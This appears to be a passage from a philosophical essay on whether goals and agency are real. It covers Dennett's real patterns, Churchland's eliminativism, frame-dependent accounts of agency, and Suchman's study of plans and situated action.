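Dennett next turned to the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, for a case in which goals appear in something whose physics is completely known. The game is a grid of square cells, each with eight neighbours and either on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. The grid has no hidden parts, and anyone who applies this rule can predict all of it perfectly.

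In Conway's Game of Life, some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider is an arrangement of five live cells that reappears every four ticks, one square further along the diagonal. The cells themselves don't move, but enthusiasts talk of gliders travelling and of "eaters" that swallow them, and they use these descriptions to predict what will happen without calculating what each cell will do. Their predictions can fail, because stray debris can break a glider.

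In principle, someone could build a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, from gliders and eaters. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a version able to copy itself would occupy about $10^{13}$ cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Dennett imagines such a machine playing chess against itself. An observer who knows only Conway's rule has to make roughly $10^{18}$ updates to find the next move, covering a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks. An observer who realises that the machine is playing chess can look for White's best move and translate it into the stream of gliders that will represent it. This prediction may fail if the program plays badly or debris hits the machine, but the observer can make it without a computer.

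The observer needs a key matching gliders to chess moves, and the key's length counts towards $L(M)$. Over a whole game, the key shortens the description by much more than its own length. The example shows that a system made only of cells obeying a trivial rule can have a pattern that can be described concisely only in terms of chess and winning. It doesn't show that such a pattern could exist without a planner inside, since the machine is running a chess program that may well compare moves.

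### Whether a shorter description amounts to existence

An observer who could do $10^{18}$ updates in an instant would not need any of these shortcuts. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this as an objection, imagining Martians who find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. The Martians predict Wall Street particle by particle and never attribute a belief to anyone. If people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who need the shortcut, then beliefs seem to belong to the observer's description rather than to the people described.

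Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords, but they may not see that countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Good enough physicists could calculate each of those alternatives, but they would need the idea of ordering shares to say what the alternatives have in common.

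Dennett also imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what follows a telephone call. Mrs Gardner's husband rings to say he will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating the whole drive, including every junction and near-collision. Unless the Martian also sees people as having beliefs and desires, it will find the human's success inexplicable.

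So the observer's limitations determine who needs the short description, not whether it exists. Similarly, for Gładziejewski, whether a compression exists is a mathematical question, while the user's aims and abilities determine how much detail to lose and how much calculation to accept.

This seems right about objectivity, but existence is harder to establish because anyone can define an abstract object. Dennett's example is his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. It is defined as exactly as a centre of gravity, but nobody has any use for it. He thinks scientists are right to take centres of gravity more seriously because they help to represent real forces. Presumably, we should take beliefs seriously only if they are useful in a similar way.

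Dennett's best evidence that beliefs cause behaviour is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning affects the crowd more than changing its colour does. An experimenter who varied these things one at a time would find that the size of the crowd depends on what people come to believe. Dennett concludes that beliefs have causal powers even if they are not separate objects in the head. Similarly, a boat's low centre of gravity helps keep it upright, although no one could find the centre of gravity by searching the hull.

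This is a stronger test than compressing a record of past behaviour. "Takes the quickest way to the station" summarises the behaviour of both travellers in the opening example equally well until the council closes the short route, after which it is true only of the planner.

The philosopher Richard Rorty doubted that any sort of realism explains why the intentional stance works. Dennett suggests that Rorty might attribute its apparent success to mutual encouragement among the people who use it. Astrologers and their clients also encourage one another and see elaborate patterns in human affairs, but Dennett says that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a current nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart matches the coast.

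The comparison with astrology counts against the view that folk psychology is only a shared habit, but astrology is a weak rival. A record of what people usually do would be a stronger one, because it would also predict tomorrow's walk to the station quite well. Dennett later conceded that it was unfair to call Rorty's view irrealism, and that it was a tactical mistake to call his own view "mild realism".

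### Brains as compressors

Gładziejewski turns Dennett's test into an account of why people see goals and beliefs in the first place. In the most efficient code, something with probability $P$ takes $-\log P$ bits, so

$$\mathrm{TDL}(M) \approx -\log P(M) - \log P(D \mid M)$$

The total is lowest when $P(M)\,P(D \mid M)$ is highest. By Bayes's rule, this product is proportional to the model's probability given the data, so the most probable model gives the shortest description. According to predictive processing, a theory Dennett endorsed late in his career, the brain approximates this calculation by predicting its sensory input and adjusting its model to reduce the errors. If so, people learn to see a world of doors, selves and other minds by finding real patterns in their own sensations. Gładziejewski acknowledges that nobody knows whether the brain's codes are close to the most efficient.

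He also accepts the strange consequence that a brain in a vat receiving the same signals as yours would find the same patterns, and that the door in its virtual world would be as real as your door. By compressing its signals, an observer can learn the structure of things, such as how a door responds to a push, but not what ultimately has that structure.

Gładziejewski changes Dennett's view of goals considerably by locating the pattern in the observer's sensory input rather than in the other person's behaviour. On this account, a person and a puppet that gave an observer the same sensations would show the same goals, and the observer could not tell which of them was planning by compressing those sensations.

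### Whether the pattern needs an inner cause

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs could be real only if something in the brain matched them. He proposed that people think in a "language of thought", an inner code whose sentences have parts that match the parts of what a person believes. Behaviour would then be like the dot frames, in which a perfectly regular process produces a pattern that noise then partly hides. Dennett calls this view "industrial-strength" realism.

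Dennett made a second set of frames by nearly the opposite method, to show that visible order can have other origins. He scattered black dots so that they were densest around five evenly spaced positions and thinned out in between, with no edges. A program then placed a small window, three dots high, at random positions and gave all the dots in it the colour of the majority. After many repetitions, fairly sharp bars appeared, although no step specified ten black dots followed by ten white. A careful observer can tell the two sets apart because the new edges are sometimes slightly out of place. Dennett thinks it can still be sensible to call the patterns in both sets bars.

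Natural selection and learning can bring an animal's behaviour close to what a rational agent would do by preserving many small mechanisms that work, without any inner rule to pursue its goals. Birds' wings similarly conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Dennett borrows a phrase from Elizabeth Anscombe, who said that practical reasoning describes "an order which is there" when people act intentionally, rather than a process they go through.

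Beliefs and desires may seem more definite than they are partly because we describe them in words, which are discrete. If a waiter asked a customer how many baked beans he would like, the customer would have to state a desire far more exact than any he had. Dennett shares this idea about language with Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs altogether.

None of this rules out a language of thought. In 1981 Dennett treated it as a separate empirical claim and expected some loose version of it to prove correct. He argued that small additions to what a system can do tend to multiply its internal complexity, yet the brain is finite and can keep learning almost without limit. The brain must therefore use some compact, extendable system of representation, and human language is the only known model of one. He summed up the argument as "what else could it be?" and warned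 against treating it as a proof.

In 1993 Dennett defended his long-standing claim that nobody can attribute beliefs to someone without assuming that the person is largely rational. Fodor and Ernie Lepore had argued that people can attribute beliefs one at a time, without this assumption. Even if people who believed $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$" went on to believe $q$ only 87 per cent of the time, they said, the generalisation would still be useful. Dennett asked how anyone would identify the other 13 per cent of cases. If a woman filling in a questionnaire marks both premises true and the conclusion false, the natural explanation is that she misunderstood one of the sentences, and so did not hold all those beliefs. A researcher who found the sentences written in her brain would still have to show that her brain stored them as beliefs and not as memorised text, and then translate them, which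 again means assuming that she is largely rational.

This is a good argument that brain evidence needs interpreting, but not that it is irrelevant. Selection explains why behaviour looks rational in the conditions where selection took place. In new conditions, behaviour depends on the mechanism that produces it, as it did when the planner and the creature of habit came to the closed road. Fodor's requirement is too strict as a test of whether someone has a goal, but there is good reason to examine the mechanism if we want to know how far the goal will persist when circumstances change.

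### Two interpretations of Ella

Donald Davidson was closer to Dennett. Both thought that saying what someone believes is a kind of measurement of a complicated set of dispositions. Brons (2019) develops a similar idea in *Patterns, noise, and Beliefs*, arguing that a report of a belief describes a state richer than any sentence and does not specify the state's exact content. Davidson and Dennett also accepted W. V. Quine's thesis that two ways of translating a person's words can fit all the evidence, with no further fact to decide between them.

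They disagreed about how much this matters. Davidson compared two such interpretations to two temperature scales, since 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius are the same temperature. The article *A Defense of Derangement* quotes another of his comparisons, in which the numbers 1, 2 and 3 record how much someone values three options. Multiplying each number by 15 and subtracting 32 gives −17, −2 and 13, which predict the same choices because the gaps between them are still equal to each other.

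Dennett thinks interpretations of people can differ by more than a change of scale. He starts with two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones answers that his own takes less work, so he can place more bets and get just as rich.

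Jones and Brown each form an interpretation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a woman named Ella. The interpretations mostly agree, but they simplify her behaviour differently and so treat different parts of it as noise. The men bet on what she will do. Usually they agree and are right. Sometimes they agree and are wrong, and both attribute the error to noise. When they disagree, sometimes Brown wins, sometimes Jones wins and sometimes neither does, and neither man could use the results to improve his interpretation. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

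Dennett says that even if she does, it does not follow that Brown understood her better. Jones attributes his failure to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. In the last moments before her death, the evidence would have come to favour Brown's prediction, and with enough detail someone might have predicted her death earlier. But gathering that detail would have meant adopting the design or physical stance, and both men had ignored it to keep their descriptions manageable. Dennett concludes that if both interpretations are compact and reliable over the long run, they describe two equally real patterns, and no deeper fact makes one of them the truth about what Ella believed.

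He does not think that all interpretations are equally good. Someone who can defend an interpretation only by claiming that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil has lost the argument. In 1981 he also thought the chance that two radically different interpretations of the same person would be equally good was negligible in practice. He compared interpreting a person to decoding a message. The longer the message, the less likely it is that two unrelated decodings both make sense.

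In *Interpretivism*, Byrne attributes to both philosophers the idea that our best judgements of what someone believes must match the truth. Ella's case challenges this idea because two best judgements conflict. Davidson's temperature scales avoid this problem only because a formula converts one scale into the other, and no formula converts Brown's bet into Jones's.

A defender of Davidson might try to merge the two interpretations into one that keeps the successes of both. Dennett blocks this by supposing that the successes follow no pattern, so the merged version would have to list who was right on each occasion and would save nothing. He also treats a mistake about dinner and a mistake about suicide as the same sort of error. But by his own account, the choice of pattern depends partly on how dangerous errors are, so Ella's friends would have good reason to prefer Brown's interpretation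 if it better predicted what mattered most. That would make it more useful to them, but not truer. Many people will still find it hard to believe that there was no fact, the evening before, about what Ella intended. Whether anyone is really like Ella is an empirical question, and Dennett gives no example of a real person whom two conflicting interpretations have predicted equally well for long.

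## The case that agency belongs to the description rather than the system

Dennett thinks Brown and Jones can both be right about Ella, because each has found a real pattern in what she does. Some writers think even this treats goals and beliefs as more real than they are. The most radical of them, the philosopher Paul Churchland, expected scientists to give up both concepts (*Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, 1981). More recent writers take a milder view, keeping the word "agent" but denying that it marks a boundary that existed before anyone drew it.

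### A theory that might be false

People explain one another with rough laws that they rarely state. One of Churchland's examples is roughly that if someone wants $p$, believes that $q$ would lead to $p$ and is able to bring about $q$, then she brings about $q$, unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another strategy. People use this law when they say that a traveller walks to the station because she wants to catch the train. It has the same form as the physical law that a body of mass $m$ under a force $f$ accelerates at $f/m$, except that it relates propositions instead of numbers. Churchland argues that this body of laws, called folk psychology, is therefore a theory and could be false. Feeling certain through introspection that one has beliefs does not prove the theory true, because people once felt just as certain that they could see the stars turning around the earth every night.

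Philosophers call Churchland's view eliminative materialism. On this view, neuroscience will displace folk psychology, as the oxygen theory displaced phlogiston, rather than reduce it, as physics reduced temperature. Churchland points out that folk psychology explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It has particular trouble with learning. If learning consists of storing and manipulating beliefs, infants must know how to do this before they can learn anything, yet this is itself a skill they learn. Folk psychology has also stagnated. People explain one another's behaviour hardly better than Sophocles did, and they have stopped applying the theory to much of nature, where they once attributed anger to the wind and jealousy to the moon. Meanwhile, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience have come to form a single account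 of human beings, which so far has no place for beliefs and desires.

The fielder and the infant do intelligent things that goals and beliefs do not explain, which is good evidence against the claim that planning is the core of intelligence but weak evidence that the traveller has no goal. A theory of the weather can be true without explaining earthquakes. A defender can answer the charge of stagnation by pointing to expected utility theory, which turned everyday talk of wanting and believing into mathematics. Churchland concluded only that elimination was a serious possibility.

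Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, accept that his argument is valid but deny that folk psychology is an empirical theory. If they are right, no discovery about the brain could refute folk psychology. But if people talking of goals make no claims that could turn out false, then their success in predicting who will be at the station is not evidence that goals exist.

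Churchland also anticipated a defence close to Dennett's, on which beliefs and goals are abstract patterns that many different mechanisms could produce, and compared it to a defence of alchemy. The alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits such as "mercury" and "sulphur". After chemists had discovered the elements, a loyal alchemist could have said that "ensouled by mercury" only ever meant a tendency to shine, to melt when heated and to combine with other substances in the same state. Alchemy would then describe an abstract level of organisation, and no discovery about atoms could threaten it. Churchland thinks this defence would have sounded reasonable at the time and would have preserved a terrible theory.

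Churchland's alchemy story is a fair warning that any theory can survive if its defenders make it abstract enough. But Dennett also requires a pattern to reduce the effort of prediction. The doctrine of spirits would probably fail this test, since by Churchland's account the alchemists controlled materials more through know-how learned as apprentices than through the doctrine. Folk psychology passes easily. Dennett quotes a 1979 book in which Churchland calls it a marvellous achievement, unsurpassed by any other theory in its overall power to explain complex agents.

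### What a better theory would cost

Dennett accepts that neuroscientists could predict some of what folk psychology treats as noise. They could certainly do so with a complete description of someone's neurons, but such a description is like a list of every dot in a frame, and would be too laborious for almost anyone to use.

Suppose two observers predict each morning whether the traveller will take the quickest route. One relies on her goal and is wrong one morning in 20, while the other uses a theory of her brain and is wrong one morning in 100. If the errors are independent, then by the formula used for the dot frames, recording them takes an average of 0.29 bits a morning for the first observer and 0.08 for the second. If the facts about her brain take an extra 10,000 bits to state, which is less than a page of text, the brain theory would give the shorter total description only after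 about 48,600 mornings, or 133 years. These numbers are invented, and a theory that also predicted the rest of her behaviour would reach that point much sooner. But its user would also have to measure her brain again each day and work out what the measurements implied.

Dennett therefore regards Churchland's expectation as a hunch, and invites anyone who shares it to discuss the odds. He adds that few people would give up the idea of beliefs for a theory too cumbersome to use, just as few have given up the idea of tables and chairs because of physics.

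A replacement for folk psychology could still use high-level concepts, however, rather than list neurons. In *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?*, Patricia Churchland says the central claim of eliminative materialism is that today's high-level categories might be replaced by others that fit neurobiology better. She observes that scientists are already revising "memory", "attention" and "reasoning". Paul Churchland had also allowed that the correct account of cognition might be abstract. This answers the objection that a replacement would be too complex, since new concepts might be as simple to use as the old. But eliminativists still have to produce those concepts. Until they do, their argument shows only that folk psychology might have a better successor, as most theories might. A revision might also keep much of folk psychology, as when psychologists divided memory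 into several kinds without concluding that memory doesn't exist.

### Four choices about a thermostat

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making four choices, which together make up a reference frame. They start from a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts what it does in light of them.

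An observer must first decide what the thermostat includes. The box on the wall flips a switch, while the box and the boiler together heat a room, so the system's actions depend on where the observer places its boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr similarly noted that a person holding a stick may count it as part of the body or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, moving the boundary can change which policy is optimal.

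The observer must also decide which causes to consider. A wrecking ball knocks over a wall from outside, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. The thermostat is less clear, because the observer can take the dial setting as given and trace the heating to the thermostat, or trace it further back to the resident who set the dial. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own test for agents depends on the choice of variables.

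Abel and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal. One could also say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Since some goal fits any behaviour, an observer needs a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to decide which goals to take seriously.

Finally, the thermostat switches the heating on when the room cools. This is adaptation if any change in output counts, but not if the thermostat's rule has to change, because it always responds the same way to the same reading. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier theorem, by some of them, that every policy is adaptive by one standard and not by another.

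Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and say that they have neither defined a reference frame mathematically nor proved their main claim. Some of the choices seem less troubling than others. A suitcase weighs more with its contents than without them, but nobody concludes that weight depends on the observer. Choosing a boundary seems similar, since it specifies which system the question is about. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their case does not rest on the boundary alone. Adaptation seems to have two meanings, and once a speaker chooses one, we can tell from the thermostat's behaviour whether it adapts. The choice of goal is harder to deal with, because observers who agree about the boundary and the behaviour can still give conflicting answers to the same question.

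### Relative but measurable

Suppose the traveller has caught her train and is walking towards the front at 5 km/h while the train moves at 100 km/h. Her speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the platform. There is no further question about which is her real speed, yet nobody takes speed to be a matter of opinion. Once someone names the frame, everyone with a good instrument gets the same answer, and a simple rule converts one answer into another:

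$$v_{\text{platform}} = v_{\text{train}} + u$$

where $u$ is the speed of the train. So a property can depend on a frame and still be objective. Davidson made the same point with his temperature scales. Abel and colleagues claim that any measurement of agency needs a reference frame, and this does not imply that there is nothing to measure.

If an observer states all four choices precisely, it should be a matter of fact whether the thermostat qualifies as an agent. But there is no known rule for converting a verdict in one frame into a verdict in another, which was also Dennett's complaint about Davidson's comparison. In the train example, such a rule exists because the traveller is moving 5 km/h faster than her seat whether someone measures from the carriage or the platform. For a thermostat, what stays the same across frames is probably what it would do in different conditions. Observers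 with different frames can all agree that it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 22, and that it would do the same in another room, but still disagree about whether to call this agency.

An observer judging agency has good reason to prefer a frame that helps with prediction, whereas a physicist measuring speed has no reason to prefer the platform's frame to the train's. Ascribing a goal to the rock, as with Dennett's lectern, doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. Abel and colleagues call the four choices arbitrary, yet they also suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a principle for selecting frames. If it is, the choices are not arbitrary, and it becomes hard to say how their position differs from Dennett's.

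### A test of the mechanism

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the perspective and not of the system, so that it could no longer be an objective feature. The train shows that this does not follow. Their own proposal is more useful than the objection. They want to judge systems by how they process information, and they sort them into three classes:

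- A Class I system has no memory. Its output is its current input multiplied by some factor, plus noise.
- A Class II system has a memory or otherwise transforms its input, but the rule for doing so never changes.
- A Class III system changes its own rule in response to what it has done.

In symbols, a Class III system obeys

$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$$

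where $I_t$ is the input at time $t$, $R_t$ the output, $\varepsilon_t$ noise, $\mathcal{T}_t$ the present rule and $\mathcal{G}$ the way the rule changes. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, although some of them may not be.

They simulated one device of each class: a thermostatic switch, a memristor, and an adaptive memristor. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received, and the adaptive version also slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. They measured how strongly each device responded to its input over time, and how long its output took to change sign after the input did. The switch responded with constant strength and no delay. The ordinary memristor settled to a constant strength with a small, fixed delay. The adaptive memristor responded more strongly as the input signal sped up, and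 its delay kept lengthening. Anyone who repeated the simulation should get the same results, whatever they think an agent is.

The observer's choices also affect how a device is classified. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. By their definition, an observer could work out a Class I system's input from its output, but an observer cannot tell the temperature from the heating being on. Their simulated switch also flips on a fixed timetable, regardless of its input, whereas a real thermostat flips because of the temperature.

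The line between Class II and Class III also depends on how an observer describes the system. An ordinary memristor's resistance changes with its history, but Kagan and colleagues say that its rule is fixed because the same equation always governs the change. Fixed equations also govern the adaptive memristor's sensitivity, so if an observer treats that sensitivity as part of the device's memory, the adaptive memristor follows a fixed rule as well. This is the choice about adaptation that Abel and colleagues described. The choice of boundary also matters, since a thermostat and a resident who turns down the dial after a stuffy night, taken together, are presumably in Class III. The test's measurements are therefore objective, but the class it assigns still depends on what the observer counts as memory and where they draw the system's boundary.

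### Agency as a summary of other facts

A writer on AI safety argued in 2026 that agency resembles personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of someone's brain into two bodies. He thought that if we knew everything about the memories, characters and bodies of the two people who wake up, there would be no further fact about which of them is the original person. On his view, identity is a convenient summary of these other facts, and it works well as long as they occur together. Similarly, someone who asks how much agency a system has wants to know how it makes decisions and acts on them, and could in principle learn all of that without using the word "agency".

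The writer says that agency is not a natural kind, that is, a category that reflects how the world is and not merely what interests us. The practical worry is that people take a real agent to be an expected utility maximiser. Humans, who get by on impulses and heuristics, then look like unfinished versions of one, and people expect more capable systems to come closer to the ideal. Money pump arguments do not justify this expectation, for the reasons Thornley gave. The writer prefers to think of agency as built from capacities such as maintaining a boundary, modelling oneself and processing information, all of which could develop indefinitely without turning a system into a utility maximiser.

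A critic replied that the argument might prove too much. On a view that goes back to Quine, a natural kind is roughly a concept that proves useful in a successful science, and by that standard agency does as well as many concepts in biology. If a natural kind needs a sharp boundary, biology's most useful categories fail the test too, since nobody can name the generation in which one species became the next. The writer conceded that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind itself and that failing the test is no defect. The original argument had even listed species and temperature among useful constructs, so putting agency in the same group hardly shows that it is unreal.

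The part of the argument about extrapolation still holds. In adult humans, wanting things, understanding the situation, planning and acting usually occur together, so the word "agency" can cover them all. When a system has only some of them, the word may suggest abilities or motives that the system lacks.

### Agents in separate parts

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also writes about AI, has examples in which these features already come apart. He divides agency into goals, understanding of the situation, the capacity to plan and the capacity to act. Someone who makes a cup of tea wants the tea, knows where the kettle is, decides to go downstairs and has the hands to fill it. People often get some of these features from someone else:

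| Arrangement | Whose goal | Who understands the situation | Who plans | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client with a life coach | Client | Client | Coach | Client |
| Patient following a treatment at home | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Patient |
| Employee building a website to a brief | Employer | Both | Both | Employee |
| Doctor carrying out the wishes of a patient in a coma | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |

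A company separates goals from planning further. Its goal of making money for shareholders belongs to a legal entity that cannot think, and its board has a duty to plan on its behalf. Cotton-Barratt expects AI to allow more complete separations, including systems that produce good plans for any goal a user supplies but have no goals of their own.

These cases are good evidence against treating agency as one indivisible property. A doctor's skill at planning for a patient in a coma reveals little about what the doctor wants. They are weaker evidence that agency exists only in the description, because the parts of agency can be separable and still be real. The doctor and the patient together still pursue the patient's wishes, and an observer could predict what they will do by treating the pair as one agent.

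It is also unclear how freely the parts can be mixed. One commenter pointed out that capable agents make plans to improve their own understanding, as the planner does when she looks up whether the short route is open. To do this well, she needs to know which facts matter to her goal. Parts that developed together may therefore work better than parts from different sources. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that engineers may find it hard to build a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it goals.

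### Building to the description

In the usual model of agency, an agent is cleanly separated from its environment and runs an unchanging algorithm that takes in observations and sends back actions. Alex Flint, an independent researcher on AI alignment, thinks that this is an excellent abstraction but that people who use no other cannot tell which features belong to the world and which to the model. He compares them to engineers who have modelled a refrigerator as an ideal heat pump so successfully that they forget the two are different. He fears that people who believe they are agents deep down will assume that every intelligent thing must be one, and will design AI systems that fit the model exactly, even though humans fit it only somewhat.

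The writer who invoked Parfit has a related worry, that thinking of an AI system as goal-directed may change how it behaves. This could happen if engineers choose its training to suit that picture, or if it learns from text that describes AI systems as pursuing goals. The writer illustrates the worry with a contrasting story about the physicist Leo Szilard, who is supposed to have told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. The advice was useful and did no harm, because uranium behaves the same way however people think of it.

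Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, think the agent model is already narrowing research. Language models work by multiplying and transforming large arrays of numbers, and describing these operations as "beliefs" or "planning" adds no mathematical detail. Gardner and Baulin fear researchers will try to engineer vague mental states instead of improving the operations, and they would like more work on distributed systems and on physical materials that compute.

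This may be good advice about where to look for new designs, but it doesn't show that goals exist only in our description of a system. Conway's rule doesn't show that about Dennett's chess player made of cells either. Gardner and Baulin grant that the language of agency is a useful heuristic.

Flint's warning also limits the view that agency belongs to the description. If a designer writes a program with a stored goal, a world model and a search through predicted consequences, the program contains a planner that anyone can find by reading the code.

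## The case that plans guide and explain action without producing it

Programs with built-in planners already existed in 1979, when the anthropologist Lucy Suchman arrived at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto as a doctoral student. Cognitive scientists treated such programs as models of how people act. Suchman agreed that people make plans and refer to them, but she didn't think plans produce what people do.

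### Two navigators

Suchman's thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), opens with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's comparison of two ways of crossing the open sea. A European navigator charts a course, spends the voyage trying to stay on it, and has to change the plan before responding to anything unexpected. A navigator from Truk, a group of islands in Micronesia, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the hull. He can point towards his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman claims that all action, however carefully planned, is essentially like the Trukese navigator's.

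Both navigators have a goal, so the comparison is stronger evidence against detailed plans than against goals. Gladwin allowed that the intention to reach a particular island might count as a plan.

Suchman opposed what she calls the planning model, in which a person acts by finding a sequence of steps from the present state to the desired one and then carrying it out. From the mid-1960s, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built a robot called Shakey on this model. One program worked backwards from the goal to a list of actions, and a second monitored the list as the robot moved between rooms. The second program treated each step as done without checking the robot's actual movements, added a margin of error to its estimate of the robot's position, and switched on a camera only when the total error grew large.

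Suchman thinks this gets the relation between plans and circumstances wrong. She borrows the AI researcher James Allen's example of turning on a light, which usually means flipping a switch but may mean tightening the bulb in a basement or hitting the wall in an old house. The goal defines success, but what the person does to achieve it depends on her surroundings. People also often start without a definite goal, come across something they like, and decide afterwards that they had been aiming at it all along.

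A planner might try to solve this by storing enough background knowledge, but Suchman doubts that anyone could list it. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked his students to write down a short conversation on the left of a page and what the speakers had understood by it on the right. Whenever he asked them to be more precise, they found more to explain, and they eventually complained that the task was impossible. Suchman concludes that the speakers had not been drawing on a finished list in their heads. Similarly, someone who dashes out of an office does not first think that the floor continues beyond the door, although she would say she believed it if asked.

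This is good evidence against a stored list but weaker evidence against a stored model. Anyone who can add will agree that 3,412 plus 9 is 3,421, probably without having thought about it before, because they know a short method for adding any two numbers. A person's knowledge of floors and doors could work similarly.

Even if plans do not produce action, Suchman says, people use them beforehand to think about what they might do and afterwards to explain what they did. In both uses, a plan leaves out most of what happens. She cites a study of science lessons in which eight- and nine-year-olds took turns at an experiment with two identical pans of water. After one child failed with the first pan and another succeeded with the second, the children decided that the second was lucky and began to compete for it. If the experiment works, the written instructions serve as a description of what the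 children did, but that description leaves out the belief in luck and the choice of pan.

The published version, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), gives a better-known example. Someone about to canoe through rapids may study the river and plan a route. Once she is in the current, she abandons the plan and relies on her paddling skill. For Suchman, the purpose of the plan was to put her in a good position to use that skill.

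### The photocopier

Suchman tested the planning model on a machine whose designers had built it around that model. Xerox had advertised a photocopier with many features by telling customers that they need only press the green button, but customers complained that it was too complicated. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the expanded edition of 2007, Suchman describes how she persuaded colleagues to install one at the research centre and filmed co-workers trying to use it. The co-workers, who were scientists and engineers, had trouble too. She concluded that they struggled because they were unfamiliar with this particular machine, not because they lacked general technical knowledge.

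Her colleagues then designed a computerised "expert help system" for the copier, and she filmed a second group, which included some eminent computer scientists, using it for the first time. Users first answered questions about their originals and the copies they wanted. The system matched the answers to a type of job, retrieved a plan for that job, and displayed it a few steps at a time. Each set of instructions ended with an action that the machine could detect, and performing it brought up the next set. The designers assumed that anyone who carried out the instructions had understood them and was following the plan.

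The copier was a very fair test of the planning model because its functions limited what anyone could want from it, the steps had a partly fixed order, and the designers could specify what counted as doing each one correctly. But while the program ran the plan, the user had to work out from the instructions what the plan was and which parts of the copier the instructions referred to. She did this mostly by looking, reading and guessing, none of which changed the state of the machine.

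The machine therefore could not distinguish someone who had understood an instruction from someone who had performed the right action for the wrong reason. If a user closes a cover just to see what happens, and the program is waiting for that action, the next display appears and she takes it as confirmation of whatever she was thinking. A repeated instruction can also mislead her, because people usually repeat an instruction when the listener got it wrong, but the program may repeat it because there is another page to copy. Two people would clear up such a misunderstanding in a few words.

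Suchman cites a study that supports the comparison with human teachers. Instructors explained how to assemble a toy water pump, using various kinds of speech and writing. Whether the instructor and the apprentice could respond to each other mattered more than whether the instructions were spoken or written. Instructors who could get no response tended to give too much detail, apparently to prevent every possible mistake. Those working face to face began with a minimal description and watched to see whether it was enough.

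In 2007 Suchman wrote that her argument applied equally to newer machines. But an assistant that could watch the user through a camera and answer questions would catch many of the copier's mistakes, so the help system's inability to see what users were doing was partly a limitation of its time. The study is better evidence about people than about machines. It shows that following even simple instructions takes work that the instructions do not describe. It does not show what that work consists of, and some of it could be planning in the narrow sense, as when a user wonders what would happen if she pressed the green button now. Beginners also have to interpret more than someone who has made the same copies every day for a year.

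### Directions to the subway

In *What are plans for?*, Philip Agre and David Chapman (1988) turned Suchman's position into a practical distinction for engineers between two ways of using a plan. If a plan is a program, the planner does all the thinking, and a much simpler "executive" carries out the steps mechanically. If a plan is a communication, the person using it treats it as advice and keeps deciding what to do.

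They give four reasons to doubt that plans are programs. First, Chapman had proved that constructing such plans quickly becomes intractable as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. Second, the world changes while the executive is working. Someone going to the kitchen for a pen may find the door closed, or may find another pen on a desk outside, and a simple executive can use that second pen only if the planner thought of it. Third, the plan has to spell out details that nobody could know in advance. Fourth, the executive has to identify the objects in the plan. If one step is to put block A on block B, it has to know which blocks those are. This is easy if the blocks have barcodes, but identifying a suitcase at an airport is much harder.

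Agre gave three people who did not know his part of Boston one sentence of directions from his flat to the subway station, about three blocks away, and all three got there. He told them to cross Essex Street, which had no sign anywhere near the crossing, and then to go left up the hill. He did not mention that they would first have to go right to get round a fence, or warn them not to mistake a driveway for the "first right". They could work these things out when they arrived. Agre and Chapman conclude that directions can be so short because the people who give and receive them share a vast amount of understanding.

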